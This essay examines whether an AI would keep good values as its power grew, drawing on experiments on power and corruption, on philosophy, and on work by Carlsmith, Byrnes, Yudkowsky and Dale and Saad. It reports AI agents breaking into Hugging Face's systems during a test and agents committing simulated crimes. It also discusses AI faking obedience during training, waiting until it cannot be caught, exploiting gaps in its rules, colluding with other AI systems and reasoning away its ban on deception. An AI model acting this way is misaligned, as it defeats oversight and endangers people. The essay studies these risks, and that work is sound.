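In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training harmed a model's answers to some questions more than others, and that the model's internal activity before this training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. This gives some support to the view that early learning leaves a lasting mark. But it gives little reason to hope that the mark will be a stable good character, because a modest amount of further training brought out a bad one.

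### What developers are trying to build

Developers also try to shape a model's character beyond what it learns from human text. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it hopes to create an agent with good values and practical wisdom that helps people because it really cares about them, which is close to benevolence. The company generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. But for now it asks Claude to put safety ahead of its other ethical commitments, and in particular not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it.

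OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on a chain of command, which ranks whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. A model's good conduct then depends less on its own moral judgement and more on the people at the top of the ranking.

These documents show what developers intend but not whether they have achieved it. Some evidence suggests that developers' choices matter. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes a virtual world in which ten agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 recorded "crimes" in 15 days, including thefts and arson, while agents based on Claude committed none. Google and Anthropic both train their models on enormous amounts of human text, so the text alone probably does not explain the difference. But this was one simulation by a start-up, and it can't show which part of the training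 was responsible.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) calls the attack inadvertent. The attack does not show what the agents valued. An agent might have joined because it wanted a better score, because it took the attack to be part of its task, or because it was continuing a pattern that other agents had begun. Agents built on the same model and responding to one another do not choose independently, so even a large number of attackers is weak evidence of a shared motive. An agent that stayed out did not necessarily have scruples, since it may never have had a reason or an opportunity to take part. To identify the agents' motives, researchers would have to repeat the test while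 changing one condition at a time, such as by removing the score or preventing the agents from communicating, and see which agents still attacked.

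## Whether good conduct survives without a balance of power

In the *Republic*, Plato describes a test of motives that changes only whether anyone can see what a person does. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd, whom later writers usually call Gyges, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such rings to a just man and an unjust man. He claims that both would rob and kill as they pleased, because people are just only when they can't get away with injustice.

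Glaucon says this to make Socrates answer it. Socrates replies that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it, so a just man would have no reason to use the ring. That may be a good argument for staying just, but it isn't evidence of how many people would. A benevolent person would also have a simpler reason not to rob people, which is that she cares what happens to them.

Gyges's ring hides him but doesn't protect him, so a victim who caught him by luck could still kill him. A superintelligence might be able to hide what it did and also defeat anyone who found out.

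### The equal-power objection

Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. People therefore have reason to treat one another well, whatever they feel. If much of human decency depends on this shared vulnerability, the human record is evidence only about agents who have equals. A superintelligence would have none, so its good conduct might not last even if it acquired its values exactly as people do. This is an objection to the fourth premise of the template argument, that the resulting agent stays benevolent as its power grows.

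Suppose someone can gain *g* by harming another person. He has a probability *q* of being caught and losing *L*, and an inner deterrent *c*, such as guilt or sympathy for the victim. He goes ahead if *g* is greater than *qL* + *c*. If *g* is 10, *q* is 0.1 and *L* is 200, the expected penalty is 20, so he holds back even if *c* is only 2. A kinder person whose *c* is 15 also holds back, so nobody can tell them apart by their behavior. If *q* falls to zero, only the first person goes ahead.

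People who say that power corrupts may mean any of four things:

- **Power removes the penalties.** *qL* falls, but the person stays the same.
- **Power changes people.** *c* falls, perhaps because powerful people stop noticing the harm they do.
- **Power reveals people.** *c* was always low, and fear of the penalties concealed it.
- **Power attracts the worst.** People with a low *c* are more likely to seek power and to get it.

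If power changes agents, a machine could be kind throughout its testing and become unkind after gaining power. If power only reveals what agents are already like, a machine that becomes cruel after gaining power was never kind. If power mainly attracts the worst people, tyrants are a biased sample, and their history is weaker evidence about a machine that never sought power.

### Giving people power at random

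Lord Acton's remark that "absolute power corrupts absolutely" is hard to test from history, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek office. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning power at random. They also paid participants real money.

In their first experiment, 162 business students in Switzerland acted as leaders, each dividing points worth money between themselves and one or three followers. An antisocial choice gave the leader more but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders also had a fourth option that was worse for the followers and much more profitable for the leader. The estimated probability of an antisocial choice was 39% with one follower and three options, 61% with three followers, 59% with the fourth option, and 78% with both.

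In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% chose the antisocial option. Then 168 of them became leaders for 15 rounds. Of these, 72 gained more power, with two extra followers after the fifth round and the very profitable option after the tenth. Among the leaders who had rejected the antisocial option beforehand, 44 of the 94 with little power (47%) never acted antisocially in the last ten rounds, compared with 13 of the 67 with more power (19%).

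The choices were anonymous and the followers could not retaliate, so fear of punishment cannot explain the difference between the groups. More than half of the leaders with little power broke their own standard as soon as they could do so safely, which supports the claim that power reveals people.

Bendahan and colleagues think that extra power also makes it psychologically easier to break a norm. Their experiment can't establish this, because it changed the temptation along with the power, and leaders whose scruples hadn't changed might also have acted more antisocially. A leader with three followers could gain 50 points by taking 20 from each of them, whereas a leader with one follower had to take 60 from a single person. The fourth option raised the possible gain from 50 points to 150. The estimated probability that a leader would act antisocially in all five rounds of a stage rose from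 20% to 25% with the extra followers, and to 39% with the larger prize.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) gives some support to the idea that power changes how people think. The experiment varied the same two aspects of power as the earlier work, though it was not an exact replication, and found that leaders with more followers showed less principled moral reasoning. Mead (2018) suggests that narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, may link power to corruption.

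### Whether good character protects people

In the Swiss experiment, leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their honesty did not detectably protect them from the effect of extra power. That effect was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, though only 72 leaders received extra power, so the testosterone finding needs replication.

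In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied moral identity, roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity behaved more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one behaved less selfishly. Feeling powerful also seemed to make the second group more alert to moral questions.

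The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can score well for honesty without thinking of herself as a moral person. The studies also differ in that the Swiss leaders had real control over other people's money, while DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power. Many experiments on the feeling of power only ask participants to remember or imagine being powerful. Bendahan and colleagues object that participants in such experiments may guess what the experimenter expects, and that the stakes are low or hypothetical.

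People can also feel more powerful without acting differently. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive pose made them feel more powerful, raised their testosterone and increased their risk-taking. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study in 2015 with 200 people and found only the increased feeling of power. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments that give participants real power, though it doesn't refute the research on moral identity, which used different methods.

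*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), a review of this research, concludes that power can bring a sense of entitlement but also frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on the individual. If that is right, a kind machine might become more helpful as it gained power, but its designers would have to know beforehand that it was kind and not just cautious.

### When the penalties disappear

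Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) found that unpaid violations fell by almost 98% once the city could confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates. The diplomats were the same sort of people before and after, so the drop was largely due to the penalties.

While they were immune, however, officials from countries with little corruption had left significantly fewer fines unpaid than the others. Whatever they had learned at home restrained some of them without any threat of punishment. Illegal parking is a very small wrong, so we cannot infer from the 98% figure how many people would commit a serious crime with impunity. The figure does show that a community can look law-abiding mainly because its laws are enforced.

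### Who reaches high office

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. They use "malevolent" to describe people with markedly high levels of traits such as psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Their examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein. They think such people might be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, since many of them crave power and some of their traits help them get it. In a violent and lawless country, for example, a politician reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a serious disadvantage.

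A modest advantage can have a large effect if it applies repeatedly. Suppose 1% of a population is malevolent, and a malevolent person is three times as likely as anyone else to win each promotion. After three promotions, about 21% of those remaining are malevolent, and after five, about 71% are. Nobody has measured the real advantage, and it presumably varies between countries.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good, and that power may have made some of the harmful leaders worse. They also say extremist ideologies have plausibly done much more damage than leaders' personalities. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused much less harm, so who holds power seems to matter.

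A machine would not have to murder its way to the top, so it would not go through the same selection as tyrants, which weakens the comparison in one way. But developers select machines too. Althaus and Baumann want AI training to reward cooperative and trustworthy behaviour so that malevolent traits do not evolve. They also warn that clever malevolent people can fake their answers on personality tests, and that many of Hitler's and Stalin's opponents misjudged them for years. A capable machine might be even harder to assess.

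### Parents, pets and restrained rulers

Parents are a counterexample to the objection that people treat each other well only when power is balanced. A toddler can't punish her father, yet most fathers don't exploit this, and many make great sacrifices for their children. Roman law gave a father the power of life and death over his children. Ancient writers record few fathers who used it on grown sons or daughters, which suggests that affection can restrain people when the law doesn't. But Roman families also commonly abandoned unwanted newborns.

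Parents have the kind of power over young children that people worry a superintelligence would have over humans, but the two cases differ in other ways. Evolution gave parents drives that favour their own offspring, and a machine would have such drives only if somebody built them in. Relatives and neighbours can usually see how parents behave. Children also grow up, so a father who mistreats his son may later depend on him. Parental love shows that kindness doesn't always require equal power, but it doesn't show that a machine would be kind to people, who are not its offspring and would never catch up with it.

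Pets come closer to the second condition, since a dog will never be its owner's equal. People feed their dogs, pay for their medical treatment and grieve when they die. Owners also neuter their dogs, decide where they live and breed them for their looks, even when this leaves a pug struggling to breathe. If a superintelligence cared about people but let them decide little, as most owners do with their pets, people might be comfortable but would have lost control of their lives.

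Pets are also treated better than most animals under human control. The pigs and chickens that people raise and kill, often in bad conditions, far outnumber pets, so dogs alone are a poor guide to how a random animal would fare. Turner and Pope would study the people who care about much weaker animals, but those people live in a society where others limit how they can act on their views.

Restrained rulers are the third counterexample. Althaus and Baumann list Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as leaders who rose within rather autocratic systems but enacted relatively beneficial policies. These men show that great power doesn't make every ruler as brutal as Stalin. Their records are mixed, though. Lee's government held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh without trial for over 20 years, and Marcus Aurelius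 left the Roman Empire to his son Commodus, who ruled it brutally.

Even an absolute ruler depends on other people. He needs soldiers to obey him, officials to collect taxes and guards who won't kill him. He also knows he will die. A superintelligence might do all this work itself, with copies that never disobey. No human ruler has had that independence, so even if every king had ruled well, the most important condition would remain untested.

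### Pride before an absent judge

Byrnes wavered for a long time on whether good conduct depends on some chance of being caught. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the problem as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, because being caught is at least possible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could make plans so unlikely to be discovered that the idea of being caught would hardly make sense, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another.

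The optimist answers that people also act from pride that needs no real audience, as when a Christian cares how he appears to Jesus. The pessimist concedes that this may work for a while, but thinks imagined judges eventually stop being enough without support from real ones. People's conduct does deteriorate when they have unchecked power over others or no social contact. The optimist cites Lee as a partial exception, and suggests that researchers might find out why people need this support and build a machine that doesn't need it.

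His best argument is based on what bothers Byrnes. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it. Yet he is hardly troubled by disagreeing with someone in public when he is confident he is right, even though he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more. It makes more sense that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and dreads falling short of that even in private.

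Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way, for instance from a dislike of confusion. He also warns against mistaking caution for niceness, because a ruthless machine that feared being caught would wait to act until it had an excellent plan.

Byrnes's argument from his own feelings can't settle how long pride lasts without reinforcement, because he has always lived among people who could catch him lying. A brain-like machine running at the speed he expects would go through 70 years of experience without an effective judge in less than a month. If imagined judges lose their influence over time, even slowly, people might have little time to notice.

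### Inner motives or incentives

The same disagreement arises about ordinary honesty. In an online debate about whether AI systems should have legal rights, one participant argued that people rarely plan elaborate deceptions because doing so rarely benefits them. Societies have developed laws and customs that punish deception, and when it starts to work, others copy the people who do it. He gave the example of students cheating with ChatGPT, which he said became common because it works. He inferred that an AI with roughly human abilities would trade and obey the law even if it wanted only to make paperclips, since prison or deactivation would stop it from making them.

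His opponent replied that most people never seriously consider stealing, let alone calculate whether it would pay. Most haven't spent months studying how to get away with it, so they can't say whether good opportunities are rare. In his view, laws work because about 99% of people want to follow norms and will help punish the rest, even at some sacrifice. If 99% had no such wish, nobody could rely on the police, judges or soldiers to enforce the laws.

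A large field experiment supports the second view, at least for small sums. Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about $13. If people were only weighing the gain against the risk, more money should have made them less honest. Cohn and colleagues suggest that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like stealing, and people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. But about half the owners heard nothing, and the employees knew that somebody had seen them accept the wallet.

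Both participants could be partly right, because incentives can create a norm that people later follow for its own sake. Even so, incentives would protect people from a superintelligence only if it still had something to gain from dealing with them. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40. But if one side has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting, it can expect 98 from a war and has no reason to leave the other side more than 2.

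The defender of incentives thinks a tiny share of the world's wealth might be enough for people, because AI could make the world so rich that such a share would give everyone a comfortable retirement. He adds that AI systems may protect weaker agents as insurance, because each expects newer systems to surpass it. But a system strong enough to prevent any successor would not need the insurance. And if its advantage kept growing, it would have reason to leave people less and less, until a settlement gave them nothing beyond what the system would already provide out of concern for them.

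## What small moral flaws do when an agent can reshape the world

Even if a machine's motives never change and it stays kind when nobody can stop it, a small flaw in its values could do enormous damage as it becomes more capable. A farmer who gives no weight to the suffering of pigs can mistreat only the pigs on his own farm, but a superintelligence with the same flaw could build farms like his across the world.

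### Why human value might be fragile

Yudkowsky thinks human value is so fragile that a future shaped by almost the right values might contain almost nothing worth having. Carlsmith discusses several of Yudkowsky's examples in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). A machine that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might keep everyone in simulations of happy lives, and one that didn't care about consciousness might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would do this much damage. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities, losing any one of which would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

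The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found builds on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure when people try hard to raise it. Among familiar options, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would mostly choose the same things as an agent with the right one. A very powerful agent can search a far larger range of options and choose whichever scores highest by its own goal. If the two goals no longer match across that larger range, a high score is no evidence that the option is good.

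For example, suppose people judge a life by its pleasure *p* and its freedom *f*, and think neither is worth much without the other. We can represent their judgement as √(*pf*), which is zero if either is missing. A machine's designer gets this slightly wrong and has the machine use the average, (*p* + *f*)/2.

| Option | Pleasure | Freedom | People's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
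| An evening of quarrelling | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| A walk alone | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Dinner with friends | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A rich, free life with advanced technology | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Permanent drugged bliss | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On the three ordinary options, the scores differ by less than 0.1 and give the same ranking, so testing the machine on such options would not reveal the flaw. When the machine becomes powerful enough to bring about the last two options, its motives stay the same, but it chooses drugged bliss, which people consider worthless.

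The example assumes that people think pleasure is worthless without freedom, and that the machine's desire for pleasure has no limit. If people instead gave pleasure a weight of 0.4 and freedom a weight of 0.6, they would score drugged bliss at 80 and prefer it too. If pleasure above 60 counted for nothing, the machine would score drugged bliss at only 30 and choose the free life. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that a machine with a huge mix of preferences would probably have at least one that it could never fully satisfy. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how such machines will turn out.

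The researcher Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, which may not be the kind of mistake a learning system makes. A face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, but systems that learn to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would miss something as basic as boredom. But these systems produce typical faces rather than searching for the face that scores highest on some measure, so their success doesn't show what would happen under such a search.

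Yudkowsky himself now gives the argument less emphasis because he thinks current training methods are too crude to produce a machine whose values are nearly right. He expects a much larger error.

A more moderate version of the worry allows for a future most people would enjoy. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that the future could fall dramatically short of what humanity could have achieved, even with abundance, no obvious catastrophe, and most people getting most of what they want for themselves. Wrongs that a society accepts without noticing, such as those Evan Williams suspects exist today, could cause this shortfall. But Forethought acknowledges a strange implication of its conclusion, which is that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that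 gamble has a reason to doubt this way of measuring value.

### Whether other people's values are safe

The argument from extreme search sets no minimum for how much two sets of values must differ before pursuing them to the extreme leads to very different outcomes, so Carlsmith asks why it should not apply to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with simulated happiness. If Yudkowsky is right about what those futures are worth, giving these friends unlimited power would be about as dangerous as giving it to a machine that wanted only paperclips.

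The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to railway lines that share track in San Francisco and Oakland and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, though, the utilitarian ideal might be a universe filled with rats on heroin, and the religious ideal an eternity spent singing hymns. Closely related theories can also diverge: classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering, so a lifeless universe would fully satisfy them.

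The same reasoning applies to a single person over time. Reading a book or falling in love can change what she values. If tiny differences are disastrous under extreme optimisation, she can't trust her future self with the future, and should want to take control of it now. Reflection might not help, because two people who start from slightly different values could still reach different conclusions after each carefully removes the inconsistencies in their own values.

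Carlsmith does not accept this extreme distrust. He argues that the assumptions lead toward it, but he thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-making machine would. One could resist the conclusion by supposing that people would mostly agree after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Wei Dai's doubts about human values outside familiar conditions make that hypothesis harder to take for granted.

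If the fragility argument applies to people, it threatens the fourth premise of the template argument more seriously than the history of tyrants does. A tyrant's crimes may only show that the wrong person had power, but the fragility argument implies that even a machine with an admirable person's values could ruin the future for everyone whose values differed a little. If the argument fails for people, the reason it fails might also make some machines less dangerous.

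Carlsmith suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent as a dictator who optimises the universe as hard as possible. People have always had different values, and they have lived together partly because nobody could impose their preferred future on everyone else. A reader of his essay adds that if sharing the world with people whose values differ always made us worse off, population growth would be bad for us, but he doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. His comparison gives us little reason to expect that we would be safe with machines so powerful that they would gain nothing from dealing with us.

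### How people use wealth

Many people are much richer than their ancestors, so we have some evidence about what ordinary people do when they become more able to get what they want. One writer in an online debate about AI alignment draws a pessimistic conclusion from household budgets. In a breakdown of typical American household spending in 2019, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, gifts and charity made up 3.1%, and most of the rest went on things for the household itself, such as housing and cars.

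He argues that an AI that does what people ask would be like a huge increase in their wealth, which they would mostly use for themselves, their families and their friends. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, since a world where everyone is rich and spends the money on themselves could be happy. But he worries about those who are not customers. Many people dislike causing animals to suffer but still buy meat. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, people might accept that too.

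The 3.1% figure is a poor measure of benevolence. A father who buys his daughter a coat for her own sake is acting benevolently, but the purchase counts as household consumption. The figure also leaves out unpaid help and the taxes that pay for schools and hospitals. It is better evidence of how far people's concern extends, and it suggests that most people give strangers much less weight than their families.

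Another objection is that people may run out of things to want for themselves. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year and gives away 3.1% of it, or $1,860. If its income rose to $60 million and it wanted nothing more for itself after spending $10 million, it would have $50 million, or 83%, left for other purposes. The writer replies that people today are much richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Some wants may also have no limit, such as the wish to own a better house than one's neighbours.

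If people did run out of personal wants, they would spend the surplus on whichever aims could absorb unlimited resources. These might include helping strangers, but also spreading a religion or punishing old enemies. Great wealth could therefore make people's moral beliefs matter more, including the mistaken ones. The spending argument and the fragility argument support different conclusions here, because selfish people with limited wants might do less damage than a sincere idealist whose limitless goal is slightly wrong.

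### An AI that refuses instead of optimising

Carlsmith accepts that pursuing almost any slightly wrong long-term goal to the extreme would leave a world that people considered roughly worthless, but he denies that developers need to build an AI that pursues goals this way. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, with values so exactly right that people could let it run the future without correcting it, from a "corrigible" AI, which would have imperfect values but would not take over. Carlsmith wants something close to a corrigible AI. He notes that even with perfect values, a sovereign would probably seize control, because control would help it do good.

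Carlsmith's proposal depends on the difference between caring about outcomes and judging actions. An agent with a strict rule against lying refuses any action that involves a lie, even if telling the truth now would lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to reduce the number of lies in the world. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to judge an action by whether it follows instructions, so the AI should obey an order to shut down even though it can't follow any instructions afterwards. Such an AI could still spend years trying to make someone money, but only because the person had asked it to, and it would reject illegal ways of doing so if told to stay within the law.

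He thinks motives of this kind can tolerate more error. Recognising an unfamiliar picture of a cat requires a less exact idea of cats than producing the most cat-like image possible. Likewise, an AI might have a slightly odd idea of honesty and still refuse every lie that mattered. In the example of pleasure and freedom, suppose the machine rejects any option whose freedom is below 5. Even if it overestimates freedom by a fifth, it will still reject drugged bliss, which has none.

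But an agent that also wants an outcome has a reason to search for gaps in its rules. Suppose it finds an option with 300 units of pleasure and exactly 5 of freedom. The option passes the test and gets a machine score of 152.5, but people would score it at about 39, well below the free life. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Carlsmith concedes that even an AI with perfectly human ideals of virtue could have this problem if it had so many ways to take over that some broke none of its rules.

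Carlsmith also concedes that the strength of the rules is hard to get right. If they are too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh them, and if they are too strong, the AI may avoid useful actions because of a tiny risk of breaking one. The AI's understanding of a rule could also change as it learned more about the world. An AI might pretend to be obedient during training, or obey sincerely until it first had a real opportunity to seize power, and developers might not get a second chance. He also takes seriously the possibility that advanced minds tend to resist being servants, and that there are ethical objections to making them servants.

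His case is therefore strongest for AI systems whose powers people can still limit. He hopes such systems would do enough safety research to give people better options before anyone builds a superintelligence. This seems more achievable than specifying perfect values, but it depends on useful, obedient systems arriving before uncontrollable ones.

Even a perfectly obedient AI would carry out the mistaken or selfish aims of whoever instructed it. It might refuse to seize power for itself but still help a dictator seize power. At Józefów, a few men refused to shoot, but obedient machines would refuse only if someone with authority over them had told them to refuse such orders.

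### Other choices of values

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) warn that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, given humanity's moral record. A designer could try to improve those preferences before giving them to a machine.

Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for doing this is coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had grown further together, and would act on the wishes they would then share. Better information could correct many errors that contribute to atrocities. The woman in Myanmar who supported the persecution of the Rohingya out of fear might have changed her mind if she had known the truth. It is less clear that information would have changed Eichmann, who knew what he was doing and wanted to finish it.

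The proposal could also inherit biases from its starting point, because someone must decide whose wishes to include and what counts as thinking more clearly. If the designers excluded animals, the people included might or might not choose to protect animals after reflection. If the AI optimised the whole future according to the result, a small error in the extrapolation could matter as much as an error in the original values, so Carlsmith suspects the proposal would require much more precision than obedience does.

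A designer could also base an AI's values on evolutionary psychology, which studies the motives that natural selection gave people. The designer could start with care for children, loyalty to friends and a sense of fairness. These motives are better understood than idealised wishes, and people in many cultures share them. But evolutionary psychology also describes favouritism towards relatives, hostility to outsiders and a desire for revenge. An AI that faithfully copied human motives would have these too. To leave them out, the designer would need some other standard for deciding which motives to keep, because evolutionary psychology explains why people have a motive, not whether it is good.

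Some philosophers think that the evolutionary origin of a value can count against it. Dale and Saad illustrate such debunking arguments with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. In a debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

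Philosophers have used evolutionary debunking arguments against selfishness, revenge and the view that animals matter less than humans. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that these arguments don't undermine universal benevolence, because evolution doesn't explain it in the same way. Other debunkers think the arguments undermine every moral belief. All these arguments are controversial, and one common reply is that the same reasoning would undermine beliefs we have good reason to keep.

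An AI might be convinced by an unsound debunking argument. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty, then rejects the importance of friends and family on the same grounds. The AI could also notice that fallible humans chose its values and conclude that it has no reason to keep them. Debunking arguments are a problem for Carlsmith's plan too. Joshua Greene has argued that moral rules about actions have weaker justification than concern for outcomes. An AI that accepted his argument might discard its rule against deceiving people but keep its long-term goals. Hiding such arguments from a capable AI would probably fail, since it could find them online or work them out itself.

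Dale and Saad therefore suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks and ways of reasoning. No member could act alone, and the parliament could act only if most or all members agreed. They hope that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead the rest, so that a bad argument leads to inaction, which people can correct later.

A proposed experiment would use three copies of GPT-4, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral rules and one as a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution, not any moral truth, explains why humans think premature death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If action required unanimity, one vote against would be enough to save the person.

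Requiring every member to agree means that some good proposals will be rejected. If each member independently approves a good proposal 80% of the time, three members will all approve it about 51% of the time, and ten members only about 11%. Dale and Saad accept that the method suits situations where waiting is safe and would work badly in a car on a motorway. They also warn that members who talk to one another could collude or fall into groupthink. Three copies of one model may share more assumptions than one would expect from their different moral theories.

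The parliament would also share a weakness of human legislatures, since a rule against hasty action protects whatever is already happening. In 1800, a parliament that required unanimity for any change could have left slavery in place because one member defended it. Today, the same rule might prevent a machine from starting a new atrocity while leaving industrial farming untouched.
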